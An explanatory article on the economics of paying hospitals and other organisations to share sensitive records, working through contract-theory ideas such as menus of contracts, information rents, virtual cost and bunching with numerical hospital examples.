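# Contracts for paying organisations to share sensitive records

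## What does the collector want, and what does it not know?

A data-sharing contract is an agreement in which an organisation that holds records, such as a hospital or a bank, supplies them to someone else in return for a reward. Contract theory, the branch of economics that deals with agreements between parties who know different things, treats the design of such a contract as a problem for the party who pays, the *collector*. The collector wants records good enough for its purpose and wants to spend as little as possible. The *organisation* knows what sharing would cost it and roughly how good its records are, but the collector has to set its terms without knowing either. Economists call the collector the principal and the organisation the agent.

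Hospitals already sell records. According to Caixin's *Chinese Hospitals Are Selling Patient Data to Fuel the AI Boom* (2026), a university hospital in Shandong province sold a company the de-identified histories of more than 1,000 liver-failure patients for 30,000 yuan ($4,399), or about four dollars a record. The buyer wanted to develop an AI model for diagnosing liver disease. An outsider cannot easily tell what the sale cost the hospital, and so cannot easily judge whether four dollars was a good price for it.

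In a simplified version of that deal, a company is developing a test that predicts liver failure and wants 1,000 patient records from each of three hospitals: Ash, Birch and Cedar. The company is the collector and each hospital is an organisation. All figures for the hospitals are invented.

### What sharing costs a hospital

Someone has to prepare the records. *Resource implications of preparing individual participant data from a clinical trial* reports the work this took for two British trials. An anonymised dataset on 2,437 people with epilepsy took 50 staff hours and £3,185, and one on 146 children with neurodevelopmental problems took 39.5 hours and £2,540. The epilepsy dataset covered nearly 17 times as many people but cost only a quarter more (£1.31 per person against £17.40), so most of the cost seems to be fixed. Trial data are tidier than ordinary hospital records, which need cleaning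 and annotation. An industry insider quoted by Caixin compared unprepared records to half-finished apartments that nobody will buy. In *Beijing Tongren Hospital sells data for drug R&D* (Chen, 2026), the president of the hospital, which has sold eye-patient data to two drug companies, says that costs vary a great deal with the depth of labelling. The collector can look up wages but cannot see the state of Birch's archive.

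A sale also creates a second place from which the records can leak. *Does Sharing Make My Data More Insecure?* (Zhang, Pang and Wattal, 2019) raises the possibility that hospitals in a data exchange become more attractive targets and invest too little in security. The Ponemon Institute's estimate for 2016, cited in *Understanding the Relationship Between Data Breaches and Hospital Advertising Expenditures*, was $402 in direct and indirect costs per stolen healthcare record. At that rate, a leak of 1,000 records costs $402,000. If the seller bore the whole loss, a 1.1% chance of such a leak would be enough to cancel the expected gain from a $4,399 payment. The comparison is rough, because the estimate is an American average and leaks of de-identified records should do less damage. The hospital cannot inspect the collector's security, and the collector does not know how much of a loss the hospital's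 insurance and reserves would absorb.

Patients may object even if nothing leaks. In a British survey of 1,518 people, *Public Awareness of and Attitudes Toward the Use of AI in Pathology* found that 84% supported the use of de-identified health data by public bodies outside the health service to develop AI, against 57% for commercial research organisations. Only 45% trusted commercial organisations not to use the data for something else. A hospital therefore loses more goodwill by sharing the same records with a company than with a university. It is harder to estimate how many patients would leave as a result, and the best numbers come from breaches, not sales. Public Citizen's *Study finds consumer medical data breaches can cause consumers to switch providers* describes a study of location records in Seattle, in which 77% of consumers cut their visits by 18% after a breach, and the effect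 lasted at least ten months. Lawful, consented sharing presumably has a far smaller effect. The hospital can judge its patients' mood better than the collector can, though perhaps not well.

Sharing records may also benefit an organisation's rivals. *Health Information Exchange, System Size and Information Silos* (Miller and Tucker, 2014) found that hospitals in larger systems were more likely to exchange patient records within the system and less likely to exchange them with outsiders. This reluctance was stronger where patients' insurance made it easy to leave, which is consistent with a fear of losing them. That fear has some basis. *Sharing information electronically with other hospitals is associated with increased sharing* (2020) found that the number of patients two hospitals had in common rose by 2.6% once both joined an exchange, and by 3.1% in competitive markets. Detailed records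 can also expose a hospital's practices and results.

Those hospitals exchanged named records for treatment. A de-identified dataset does not help a patient to move, but it can improve a product that a competitor uses. *Pareto-Optimal and Strategyproof Data-Sharing Between Competitors* (Colin-Mourre, Garrido-Lucero and Loiseau, 2026) models this effect for firms that compete through their predictive models. More data raises a firm's precision, the chance that a visitor buys. In the simplest version of the model, visitors divide between firms in proportion to precision. If two firms have precisions of 0.8 and 0.6, the better firm attracts 0.8/1.4, or 57%, of visitors and sells to 46% of the market. If it gives its rival enough data to reach 0.8 and receives nothing in return, its share of visitors falls to half and its sales to 40% of the market. The collector can find out which hospitals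 compete, but not how much business Ash expects to lose.

For the contract, these items add up to one number, the smallest reward the hospital would accept. The collector can guess at parts of it, but only the hospital knows the total.

### Cost, quality and care

The collector doesn't know a seller's costs or how informative its records are. *Buying Data of Unknown Quality* (Hu, Wainwright and Bates, 2026) describes each seller by two private numbers: *c*, the cost of supplying one record, and *V*, which is larger the less a record tells the collector about the quantity it wants to estimate. With *n* records, the collector's squared error is roughly *V*/*n*, so a seller's cost per unit of information is *c* × *V*. Ranking sellers by this measure can reverse their ranking by price.

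Suppose Ash can supply a record for €15 and Birch for €25. Ash mostly sees patients for routine check-ups, so its records contain little information about liver failure and its *V* is 4. Birch runs a liver unit, and its *V* is 1. The collector needs 4,000 records from Ash to match the accuracy of 1,000 from Birch. Ash's records would cost €60,000 to supply and Birch's would cost €25,000, so a collector who asked only about the cost per record would wrongly choose Ash.

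Quality in this sense is fixed before anyone signs, because Ash cannot change which patients it treated. Care is chosen after signing, when a hospital decides how thoroughly to remove duplicate entries, check dates and label scans. The collector does not observe this work. Hu and colleagues leave care out and study only the choice between sellers whose quality is given. But when a file turns out to be poor, the collector often cannot tell whether the hospital had poor records to begin with or prepared them carelessly.

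Each of these unknowns needs a different remedy, and a higher flat price addresses none of them. A collector can learn about a hospital's costs by offering several deals and seeing which one the hospital takes. It can test delivered records for quality, and a hospital that expects the test has less reason to exaggerate. To get the hospital to take care with the records, the collector has to make part of the reward depend on something that such care improves.

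### The terms of a contract

An organisation's *type* is what it knows about itself that the collector does not, such as Birch's cost of €25 a record. The *reward* is what the collector gives in return for the records. In this example it is money, but it could also be access to other data or to a finished model. A *menu* is a list of contracts, each pairing a delivery with a reward, and every organisation may choose from it. *Finding the Sweet Spot for Data Anonymization* (Eldosouky, Das and colleagues, 2021) assumes that the collector makes take-it-or-leave-it offers, so a hospital can refuse but cannot haggle. The collector may make the offer once or repeat it in later rounds.

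Suppose the collector offers a menu of two contracts, one for 1,000 plain records and one for the same records with physician-labelled scans. Ash has its own labelling team, so it can fulfil the second contract cheaply.

| Contract | Reward | Ash's cost | Birch's cost | Cedar's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain records | €30,000 | €15,000 | €25,000 | €45,000 |
| Labelled records | €70,000 | €40,000 | €90,000 | €110,000 |

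Cedar loses money on both contracts, so it stays out. Neither contract meets its *participation constraint*, also called individual rationality, which requires that an organisation do at least as well by sharing as by refusing. Birch meets the constraint with plain records, which leave it €5,000 after costs. The table simplifies by counting refusal as zero. A hospital that refuses can end up worse off than before if its rivals gain from sharing.

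Ash earns €15,000 on plain records and €30,000 on labelled ones, so it picks the labelled contract, while Birch picks the plain one. If the collector meant those contracts for those types, the menu satisfies *incentive compatibility*: each type does best with the contract meant for it. Nobody has to ask Ash what its costs are. (Ash's €30,000 above cost is an information rent, money it earns only because the collector does not know that cost.)

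Meeting one of the two conditions can break the other. The collector might raise the reward for plain records to €50,000 to attract Cedar, the most expensive hospital. Cedar would then earn €5,000 and accept. But Ash, the cheapest hospital, would earn €35,000 on plain records, more than on labelled ones. It would switch to plain records, and the collector would lose the labels it wanted from Ash.

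In the theory, *hidden action*, or moral hazard, means effort or care that the collector cannot observe. For example, Ash's contract might require two physicians to read each scan. If only one reads it and Ash enters the label twice, the collector cannot tell from the file.

### Two measures of privacy

A hospital can lower the risk to patients by removing detail from its records before sharing them, but this makes the records less useful. Contracts need a measure of how anonymous the records will be, and k-anonymity is one. A dataset is k-anonymous if each record looks the same as at least *k* − 1 others on the attributes that an outsider could use to identify someone. The number *k* is the anonymisation level. The hospital first deletes names and addresses. It then makes details such as age and postcode less specific, and may drop unusual records that would otherwise force it to remove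 more detail from the rest.

| Age, original | Postcode, original | Age, released | Postcode, released | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 34 | 20114 | 30–39 | 201xx | Hepatitis B |
| 38 | 20187 | 30–39 | 201xx | Cirrhosis |
| 52 | 20431 | 50–59 | 204xx | Liver cancer |
| 57 | 20456 | 50–59 | 204xx | Liver cancer |

The released columns have *k* = 2, since every combination of age band and postcode area appears twice. Someone who knows that a 38-year-old neighbour is in the table has a one-in-two chance of picking the right row. Eldosouky and colleagues consider two attacks that improve on those odds, and both work on this four-row table. In a background-knowledge attack, the attacker knows that the neighbour is vaccinated against hepatitis B and can rule out that diagnosis, which leaves cirrhosis. A homogeneity attack works on the patients in their fifties because they share a diagnosis,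 so the attacker learns it without knowing which row is whose. A higher *k* does not rule out this second attack.

Differential privacy limits what a published result can reveal about any one person, usually by adding random noise. A publishing procedure satisfies it at level ε if adding or removing one patient's record changes the probability of any possible output by a factor of at most *e* to the power ε. That factor is about 1.1 when ε is 0.1 and about 2.7 when ε is 1, so a larger ε means a larger privacy loss.

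### How records differ from ordinary goods

A hospital that sells records still has them and can sell them again. Tongren supplied both Bayer and the Chinese drug maker Hengrui with data on patients who had received the same class of eye treatment. In *Fair Data-Exchange Mechanisms*, Hakim, Papadimitriou and Yannakakis (2026) assume that all the cost of a dataset comes from collecting it and that passing it to one more recipient costs nothing. When copies cost so little, the cost of production gives little guidance on price. Buyers can copy the records too, so contracts restrict their use. Hengrui told Chen that only designated teams can open the data and that it can trace every access.

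A hospital also cannot take records back when a buyer breaks the terms, as a supplier can repossess equipment. It can only stop future deliveries and sue, and neither undoes the disclosure. Some forms of delivery give the hospital more control. Caixin's *China's Hospitals Are Turning Patient Data Into a Cash Cow* (2026) describes exchanges that aim to keep data "usable but not visible" by having buyers work with the records in a controlled environment. A hospital can close such an environment, but the buyer still keeps what it has already learned.

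The people described in the records do not sign the contract. In the United States, hospitals can sell properly de-identified data without patients' consent (Fierce Healthcare, *Hospitals are fueling AI innovation, should they own a piece of it?*). In the theory, harm to patients counts only to the extent that it affects the hospital through liability, lost trust or a conflict with its own mission. A contract can therefore satisfy every constraint on Ash and the collector and still leave Ash's patients worse off. Such sharing can involve many patients. In 2017, the British data protection regulator found that the Royal Free hospital trust had broken the law when it shared 1.6 million patient records with Google's DeepMind, because it had not adequately informed patients (Sagkriotis, 2026, *Trust and trade*).

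Finally, a dataset's worth depends on what else the collector holds. Under Hu and colleagues' error formula, a second batch of 1,000 equally good records halves the error, while a third removes only another sixth of the original error. This assumes all the records are new. If Cedar's liver patients also attend Birch, Cedar's file may add almost nothing once the collector has Birch's. Cedar's costs are the same either way, so the collector cannot set a fair reward for one hospital without looking at the others.

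These features also distinguish an organisation from an individual who sells personal data. Someone who sells their own location history bears most of the harm and can weigh it against the payment. A hospital sells information about other people, pays staff to prepare it and may have competitors to worry about. It may also care about more than money. In Miller and Tucker's model, a hospital weighs the quality of care alongside costs and revenue. Several people are also involved in its decision. The director of one Beijing hospital told Caixin that ethics review "must not be a formality", so a committee can refuse a deal the finance office likes.

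An organisation's size also matters to the collector, because losing Birch could end the project, whereas one person's refusal hardly affects an estimate. A hospital can also use accountants and lawyers to work out its costs, so the theory's assumption that an organisation knows its own type is more plausible than the same assumption about a person clicking through a consent form. The assumption is weakest for a first sale, such as the Shandong deal, which was the first of its kind in the province. A hospital making a first sale has to guess at breach risk and patients' reactions much as the collector does.

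## How does a menu of contracts deal with hidden costs?

The menu of plain and labelled records separated Ash from Birch, but it may not be the collector's best menu. To find that menu, the collector must weigh what each contract brings in against how much it tempts other types to choose it. With one hospital and two possible costs, the problem is small enough to solve by hand.

This example uses Birch alone, with new figures. Birch can supply its records with more or less detail, such as extra blood values, scan labels or follow-up dates. It supplies *q* units of detail for a reward *t*, with all money in thousands of euros. The detail is worth 20√*q* to the collector, so 25 units are worth 100 and 100 units are worth 200. Each unit costs Birch 1 if its archive is in good order and 2 if it is not. Birch knows which is the case, while the collector thinks the two are equally likely. The example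 leaves out known fixed costs because they would add the same sum to every reward. Apart from the figures, this is the basic model in Laffont and Martimort's *The Theory of Incentives I* (2001).

### Why the full-information terms fail

If the collector could see the archive, it would buy detail until the next unit was worth no more than it cost. The next unit is worth 10/√*q*, the derivative of 20√*q*. If each unit costs 1, setting 10/√*q* equal to 1 gives *q* = 100, so the collector would pay Birch exactly its cost of 100 and keep a profit of 200 − 100 = 100. If each unit costs 2, the same calculation gives *q* = 25, a payment of 50 and a profit of 100 − 50 = 50. The average profit, 75, is the full-information benchmark.

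Now suppose the collector cannot see the archive and offers both contracts as a menu.

| Contract | Birch's profit if its cost is 1 | Birch's profit if its cost is 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 units for 100 | 0 | −100 |
| 25 units for 50 | 25 | 0 |

Birch takes the smaller contract whatever its own cost is, so the collector always gets 25 units for 50. The collector earns 100 − 50 = 50, a third less than the benchmark.

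The collector can fix this by raising the reward for 100 units to 125. A low-cost Birch then earns 25 from either contract and has no reason to avoid the large one. The collector can add a few euros to break the tie, which the theory ignores. The collector's profit is 200 − 125 = 75 if Birch's cost is low and 50 if it is high, or 62.5 on average. Both types now deliver the full-information amounts, but the collector can still increase its profit.

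### One contract per type is enough

A collector cannot gain by replacing the two contracts with a more complex procedure, such as several rounds of haggling or a questionnaire with penalties. Under the *revelation principle*, a menu with one contract per type can achieve any result that such a procedure leads to when the organisation acts in its own interest.

To prove this, suppose that in some elaborate procedure, with each type playing as well as it can, a low-cost Birch delivers *q*₁ for *t*₁ and a high-cost Birch delivers *q*₂ for *t*₂. The collector then replaces the procedure with a menu of those two contracts. A low-cost Birch could already have got *q*₂ for *t*₂ by behaving as a high-cost Birch would, and it preferred not to, so it will not pick that contract from the menu either. The same reasoning covers the high-cost type. Myerson (1981) argues in *Optimal Auction Design* that,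 with several bidders, anyone who gains by lying to the seller in the simplified version could already have gained in the original auction by "lying to himself".

Many papers instead write the menu as a rule: Birch reports its cost, and the collector applies the terms it announced for that report. Reporting a cost then amounts to picking a contract. *Regulating a Monopolist with Unknown Costs* (Baron and Myerson, 1982) uses this form for a regulator who sets a monopolist's prices and subsidies based on the cost the firm reports.

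The principle assumes that the collector keeps to its announced terms even after Birch has revealed its cost by choosing a contract. The principle is also weaker when hospitals' rewards depend on one another's reports. Honest reporting is then one equilibrium, but, as the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007) points out, the participants may settle into a worse one.

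### Which constraints bind

A menu for the two types has to satisfy four conditions.

| | Low-cost type | High-cost type |
|---|---|---|
| Participation | *t*₁ − *q*₁ ≥ 0 | *t*₂ − 2*q*₂ ≥ 0 |
| Incentive compatibility | *t*₁ − *q*₁ ≥ *t*₂ − *q*₂ | *t*₂ − 2*q*₂ ≥ *t*₁ − 2*q*₁ |

Only the high-cost type's participation constraint and the low-cost type's incentive constraint bind at the optimum, meaning that they hold with equality and stop the collector from paying less.

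A low-cost Birch can always take the high-cost contract and fulfil it at lower cost. If that contract lets the high-cost type break even, the low-cost type earns *q*₂ on it, because each of the *q*₂ units costs it 1 less. The collector can therefore ignore the low-cost type's participation constraint. To avoid overpaying, the collector lowers *t*₂ until the high-cost type just breaks even, at *t*₂ = 2*q*₂. It then lowers *t*₁ until the low-cost type is just willing to take the large contract, at *t*₁ = *q*₁ + *q*₂.

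The low-cost type's profit of *q*₂ is its information rent. In general, this rent equals the difference in unit cost times the amount the *high-cost* type delivers, so it does not depend on how much the low-cost type delivers.

The remaining condition is that the high-cost type must not prefer the large contract. At these rewards it would earn *q*₁ + *q*₂ − 2*q*₁ = *q*₂ − *q*₁ from that contract, so it has no reason to switch as long as *q*₁ is at least as large as *q*₂. Adding the two incentive constraints gives the same inequality, so every incentive-compatible menu must require at least as much detail from the low-cost type as from the high-cost type.

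This result depends on *single crossing*, also known as the Spence–Mirrlees condition, which means that the type with the lower cost also has the lower cost for each *additional* unit, however much it already delivers. On a graph of reward against detail, the combinations that leave a low-cost Birch equally well off form a line with slope 1. For a high-cost Birch, the slope is 2, so a line for one type can cross a line for the other only once. A menu can therefore separate the types by paying between 1 and 2 for each extra unit of detail, because only the low-cost Birch gains from supplying more at that price.

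Single crossing could fail in practice. For example, a hospital with a tidy archive but only a few specialists might supply its first 50 units cheaply, while its later units cost more than they would elsewhere. A large contract would then no longer appeal most to that hospital, and the collector could not infer costs from the chosen amount alone.

### Trading detail against rent

With both rewards fixed by the binding constraints, only the two amounts of detail are left to choose. The collector's expected profit is

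½(20√*q*₁ − *q*₁ − *q*₂) + ½(20√*q*₂ − 2*q*₂).

The low-cost type's delivery, *q*₁, affects the collector's payoff only through its value and its true cost, so the collector keeps it at the full-information amount, *q*₁ = 100.

Each unit the collector plans to buy from the high-cost type costs it 2 if Birch is that type, and 1 in extra rent if Birch is the low-cost type. Since the two cases are equally likely, the collector should treat the unit as if it cost 3. Setting 10/√*q*₂ = 3 gives √*q*₂ = 3.33 and *q*₂ = 11.11. The high-cost reward is 2 × 11.11 = 22.22, and the low-cost reward is 100 + 11.11 = 111.11.

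| Contract | Value to collector | Collector's profit | Birch's profit if its cost is 1 | Birch's profit if its cost is 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 units for 111.11 | 200 | 88.89 | 11.11 | −88.89 |
| 11.11 units for 22.22 | 66.67 | 44.44 | 11.11 | 0 |

If Birch's cost is low, it is indifferent between the contracts and takes the large one. If its cost is high, it takes the small one. The collector earns 66.67 on average.

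Cutting the delivery from 25 units to 24 loses only about 0.02 of net value and saves 1 in rent. The loss is small because 25 was the efficient amount, so the last unit was worth almost exactly what it cost. Each further cut loses more value. At 11.11 units, the next unit to cut is worth 3 and costs 2, so giving it up would lose 1 and save 1, and the collector stops there. The collector ends up 8.33 below the benchmark of 75. Two-thirds of this shortfall, 5.56, goes to Birch as expected rent. The remaining 2.78 is the net value of detail that Birch never delivers.

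For other odds, let *p* be the probability of the low cost. The rule for the high-cost type becomes

value of the next unit = high cost + *p*/(1 − *p*) × (high cost − low cost).

The right-hand side is the *virtual cost*, which is the true cost plus the extra rent the collector must pay lower-cost types because of the purchase. As *p* rises from 0.2 to 0.8, the virtual cost rises from 2.25 to 6 and the high-cost type's delivery falls from 19.75 units to 2.78. The delivery never reaches zero in this example because the first small amounts of detail are extremely valuable. If each deal also had a fixed cost, the collector might do better not to contract with a high-cost Birch.

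Laffont and Martimort stress that this loss does not by itself justify public intervention, since an authority that knew no more than the collector would face the same constraints. But the authority might weigh the outcomes differently. A public health agency that valued a euro in Birch's accounts as much as a euro in its own would not mind paying rent, so it would choose the repaired menu, with rewards of 125 and 50, and get the full-information amounts of detail. The collector cuts the detail because it wants to keep the money.

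The solution also relies on the collector being free to set rewards. Amador and Bagwell (2022), in *Regulating a monopolist with uncertain costs without transfers*, study Baron and Myerson's regulator without that freedom and find conditions under which its best policy is to cap the price.

### Three possible costs

Suppose Birch's unit cost may also be 1.5, and the three possible costs are equally likely. Each type could now imitate two others, so there are six incentive constraints. Because of single crossing, the collector only has to stop each type from imitating its neighbour, provided that deliveries do not rise with cost. If the middle type is willing to supply the extra detail that separates its contract from the smallest one, the lowest-cost type is even more willing, because the same detail costs it less.

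The optimal menu follows from the same steps as before.

| Unit cost | Virtual cost | Detail | Reward | Rent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 100 | 118.06 | 18.06 |
| 1.5 | 2 | 25 | 43.06 | 5.56 |
| 2 | 3 | 11.11 | 22.22 | 0 |

Each type's cost is 0.5 above that of the next cheaper type, so buying a unit from one type raises the rent of every cheaper type by 0.5. Because the types are equally likely, each cheaper type adds the full 0.5 to the virtual cost. The middle type has one cheaper type, so its virtual cost is 1.5 + 0.5 = 2. The most expensive type has two, so its virtual cost is 2 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 3.

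Rents accumulate from the bottom of the table upwards. The middle type can imitate the most expensive one and save 0.5 on each of 11.11 units, which gives it 5.56. The cheapest type can imitate the middle one, earn the same 5.56 and save another 0.5 on each of 25 units, which gives it 18.06 in total. If it took the smallest contract instead, it would earn only 22.22 − 11.11 = 11.11. The collector's expected profit is 61.11, compared with 72.22 under full information.

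### Any cost within a range

In most of the literature, the cost can take any value in a range. Here θ is the unit cost, *F*(θ) is the probability that the cost is θ or lower, and *f*(θ) is the density, which measures how likely costs close to θ are.

A hospital can always imitate one whose cost is very slightly higher, and it then saves that small difference on every unit the other delivers. Its rent must therefore grow, as cost falls, at a rate equal to the delivery *q*(θ). The hospital with the highest possible cost earns no rent. Adding up from there gives

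rent(θ) = ∫ *q*(τ) dτ, taken from θ up to the highest cost,

and the reward is the hospital's cost plus this rent:

*t*(θ) = θ*q*(θ) + ∫ *q*(τ) dτ.

Once the collector has decided how much each type should deliver, the formula leaves it no further choice about rewards.

The virtual cost comes from the same accounting. Imagine that the collector buys one more unit from every type in a narrow band of costs just above θ. The probability that Birch lies in the band is *f*(θ) times the band's width, and each unit costs about θ. But every cheaper type now earns more rent, by an amount equal to the band's width, and the probability that Birch is cheaper is *F*(θ). Dividing the whole expense by the probability of getting the unit gives a virtual cost of

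θ + *F*(θ)/*f*(θ).

The collector buys from each type until the next unit is worth exactly that much. *F* is zero at the lowest cost, so the lowest-cost type again delivers its full-information amount, while every other type delivers less than its own.

If costs are uniform between 1 and 2, then *F*(θ) = θ − 1 and *f*(θ) = 1, so the virtual cost is 2θ − 1. Setting 10/√*q* equal to the virtual cost gives *q*(θ) = 100/(2θ − 1)², and integrating *q* from θ to 2 gives a rent of 50/(2θ − 1) − 16.67.

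| Unit cost | Virtual cost | Full-information detail | Detail in the optimal menu | Rent | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 100 | 100 | 33.33 | 133.33 |
| 1.25 | 1.5 | 64 | 44.44 | 16.67 | 72.22 |
| 1.5 | 2 | 44.44 | 25 | 8.33 | 45.83 |
| 1.75 | 2.5 | 32.65 | 16 | 3.33 | 31.33 |
| 2 | 3 | 25 | 11.11 | 0 | 22.22 |

The collector's expected profit is 50 × ln 3, or 54.93, compared with 100 × ln 2, or 69.31, if it knew the cost.

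Nobody needs to print a menu with infinitely many lines. Rewriting the reward in terms of *q* turns the whole solution into a price list:

*T*(*q*) = *q*/2 + 10√*q* − 16.67, for any amount between 11.11 and 100 units.

The price of one more unit on this list is ½ + 5/√*q*, which falls from 2 at the smallest delivery to 1 at the largest. Birch keeps adding detail until that price drops to its unit cost. If its unit cost is 1.5, it stops at 25 units and collects 45.83, as in the table, without reporting anything about its archive.

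Myerson's auction paper solves the reverse problem, in which a seller does not know what buyers would pay. In one of his examples, a seller has no use for an object and faces a single buyer, whose valuation is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. The seller does best to refuse any price below 50, which gives an expected revenue of 25 but leaves it half the time with an object that the buyer wanted. Like the collector who cuts a high-cost hospital's delivery, the seller gives up some worthwhile trades to get better terms on the rest.

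### Falling deliveries are not enough

In any incentive-compatible menu, deliveries must fall as costs rise, but this condition is not sufficient. The full-information menu meets it but is not incentive-compatible. With costs between 1 and 2, a hospital with cost θ is meant to deliver 100/θ² units for a payment of 100/θ. If it instead takes the contract meant for a higher cost θ′, it earns a profit of (θ′ − θ) × 100/θ′². This profit grows as θ′ rises to 2, so every type picks the contract meant for cost 2, which pays 50 for 25 units.

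Myerson proves the exact requirement for his auctions. The equivalent requirement in the collector's setting is that deliveries do not rise with cost, the highest-cost type is willing to take part, and rents follow the integral formula. Checking a menu therefore means examining the rewards as well as the deliveries.

### When different types get the same contract

The formula for virtual cost can also conflict with the rule that deliveries must not rise with cost. Laffont and Martimort note that most familiar single-peaked distributions avoid this conflict because their virtual cost rises steadily. The conflict arises when costs cluster at the two ends of the range, with few in between.

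If the three possible costs instead have probabilities of 40%, 10% and 50%, the middle type is rare, so the collector seldom gets anything in return for the rent that buying from it creates. The middle type's virtual cost is 1.5 + (0.4/0.1) × 0.5 = 3.5, while the most expensive type's is 2 + (0.5/0.5) × 0.5 = 2.5. Under the formula, the middle type would deliver 8.16 units and the most expensive type 16.

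Rewards that stop each type from taking the contract meant for the type with the next-higher cost would be 20.24 for the 8.16 units and 32 for the 16. But the highest-cost type could supply the 8.16 units at a cost of 16.33 and earn 3.92, more than the zero it gets from its own contract. It would switch, so the menu would no longer lead each type to choose its own contract.

The collector does best by offering both types the same contract, which economists call *bunching*. The terms are based on the average of their virtual costs, weighted by probability, which is (0.1 × 3.5 + 0.5 × 2.5)/0.6 = 2.67. The shared contract is then 14.06 units for 28.13, and the cheapest type delivers 100 units for 114.06. Myerson's paper contains the general method for a continuous range of costs, now known as ironing. Where the virtual cost falls as the actual cost rises, ironing replaces it with a constant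 value over a range of types, all of which get the same terms.

Bunching can also occur when detail from the high-cost type is worth more, which is likely with records. So far, detail from a high-cost hospital was worth no more than detail from a low-cost one. Suppose instead that a disordered archive is a sign of a busy liver unit, whose records are worth four times as much, 80√*q*. With full information, the collector would want (40/2)² = 400 units from the high-cost type and only 100 from the low-cost type. Even at a virtual cost of 3, it would want 178 units from the high-cost type. Incentive compatibility rules this out because it requires the low-cost type to deliver at least as much as the high-cost type.

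Laffont and Martimort call this conflict *non-responsiveness*. The collector ends up offering both types the same contract, which in this example is 156.25 units for 312.5. The collector then can't learn anything about Birch's cost from a menu that varies only the amount of detail. With these numbers, the types can get different contracts as long as the high-cost records are worth less than three times as much as the others.

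Designing a menu is harder still when hospitals differ in several respects at once, such as the cost of detail and the cost of legal review. The collector can no longer rank them from cheapest to most expensive, and no simple condition on probabilities guarantees that each type gets its own contract.

### Timing, brokers and other hospitals

The low-cost type earns its rent because it knows its cost before it signs, but a hospital making a first sale may not know its cost yet. If Birch signs before examining its archive, it only has to break even on average. Laffont and Martimort show that the collector can then get the same deliveries as under full information without giving up any expected rent. In the example, the collector offers 112.5 for 100 units or 37.5 for 25 units, and Birch commits to choosing one after examining the archive. A low-cost Birch earns 12.5 from either contract and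 takes the large one. A high-cost Birch takes the small one and loses 12.5. Birch's expected profit is zero, and the collector earns the full 75.

This works only if a court will hold Birch to the deal after Birch discovers the loss, and if Birch is indifferent to risk. If Birch is risk-averse, the collector has to compensate it for the risk, and again gains by reducing how much the high-cost type delivers, so that Birch bears less risk.

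A neutral broker cannot remove the problem. Myerson (2007), in *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory*, considers a seller who values an object at 0 or 80 and a buyer who values it at 20 or 100. The possibilities are equally likely, and each side knows only its own value. The broker asks both for their values and, if the buyer's is higher, proposes the price halfway between. A seller with value 0 who answers honestly gets a price of 10 or 50, for an average profit of 30. The seller does better by claiming 80, which brings a sale only if the buyer's value is 100, but at a price of 90, for an average profit of 45. The best plan that treats both sides alike keeps them honest by letting some good deals fail. If exactly one side is eager to trade (a seller with value 0 or a buyer with value 100), the sale goes ahead only five times in six. Overall, a sale that would have benefited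 both sides falls through one time in twelve.

Evidence from other hospitals might help the collector more. If Ash and Birch hire from the same labour market, a low cost at one makes a low cost at the other more likely. Myerson's auction paper shows how a seller can use such a link to leave bidders with no rent. In its example, two bidders each value an object at 10 or 100, and their values match two-thirds of the time. The seller charges the winner the value they claim, and anyone who claims 10 must also accept a bet, paying 30 if the other bidder claims 100 and receiving 15 if the other claims 10. An honest bidder with value 10 breaks even on the bet on average. A bidder with value 100 who claims 10 loses an average of 15 on the bet, which cancels the average gain from the lower price.

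A hospital is unlikely to sign a contract that makes it pay when a neighbouring hospital's archive turns out to be tidy. The scheme also assumes that participants are indifferent to risk, and it has a second equilibrium in which both bidders always claim the low value. Myerson changes the payments to remove that equilibrium, but the seller must still sometimes pay the bidders. If the seller never pays them, its expected revenue falls from 70 to 66.67.

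## When does the collector gain from paying?

In the examples so far, the collector could buy less detail from an expensive hospital. For many datasets, though, a hospital either hands over its whole file or keeps it, so the collector has to decide whether to offer enough for expensive hospitals to accept.

### The threshold for including expensive hospitals

Suppose sharing costs each hospital either 10 or 20 thousand euros, with equal probability, and the collector offers them all the same reward. Every hospital accepts 20, but only low-cost hospitals accept 10. If each dataset is worth *w* thousand euros to the collector, a reward of 20 earns *w* − 20 per hospital, and a reward of 10 earns *w* − 10 from half of them.

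| Worth of a dataset | Average profit per hospital, reward 10 | Average profit per hospital, reward 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | 7 | 4 |
| 30 | 10 | 10 |
| 40 | 15 | 20 |

The higher reward pays off for the collector only if a dataset is worth more than 30, even though the higher cost is 20. If a dataset is worth 24, the higher reward would earn the collector 4 from each high-cost hospital, but it would also give an extra 10 to each low-cost hospital, which would have accepted 10 anyway.

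For other figures, let *p* be the probability of the low cost. The collector gains from including high-cost hospitals if *w* − high cost is larger than *p* × (*w* − low cost), or

*w* > high cost + *p*/(1 − *p*) × (high cost − low cost).

The right-hand side is the virtual cost from the previous section. With costs of 10 and 20, it is 22.5 if one hospital in five is low-cost and 60 if four in five are. Laffont and Martimort call the decision to leave out the high-cost type a shut-down policy. The collector's profit rises or falls in proportion to how often it buys from high-cost hospitals, so it does best to buy from them always or never.

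If costs are equally likely to fall anywhere between 10 and 20, the best reward is halfway between 10 and *w*, up to a maximum of 20. For a dataset worth 24, that is 17, which 70% of hospitals accept. Once a dataset is worth 30, the reward reaches 20 and every hospital takes part. Virtual cost also determines what a buyer spends when it can choose how many records to take. In *Signaling in Data Markets via Free Samples* (2026), the buyer's expected payment equals the expected number of samples times the seller's virtual cost.

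### Checks, breaches and benefits

The threshold also depends on how much the collector spends on checking the data. The hospital needs a larger reward if it expects losses from sharing. In *Neither Consent nor Property* (2025), for example, a seller's minimum price covers the risk of legal sanctions. Any benefit the hospital gets from sharing reduces the reward it needs.

The next table changes one item at a time, starting from costs of 10 and 20 with equal odds.

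| Change | Low cost | High cost | Worth needed to include high-cost hospitals |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Checking each file costs the collector 3 | 10 | 20 | 33 |
| Every hospital expects breach losses of 2 | 12 | 22 | 32 |
| Only high-cost hospitals expect breach losses of 2 | 10 | 22 | 34 |
| Every hospital gains 4 by sharing | 6 | 16 | 26 |
| Only low-cost hospitals gain 4 by sharing | 6 | 20 | 34 |
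| Every hospital gains 4 whether or not it shares | 10 | 20 | 30 |

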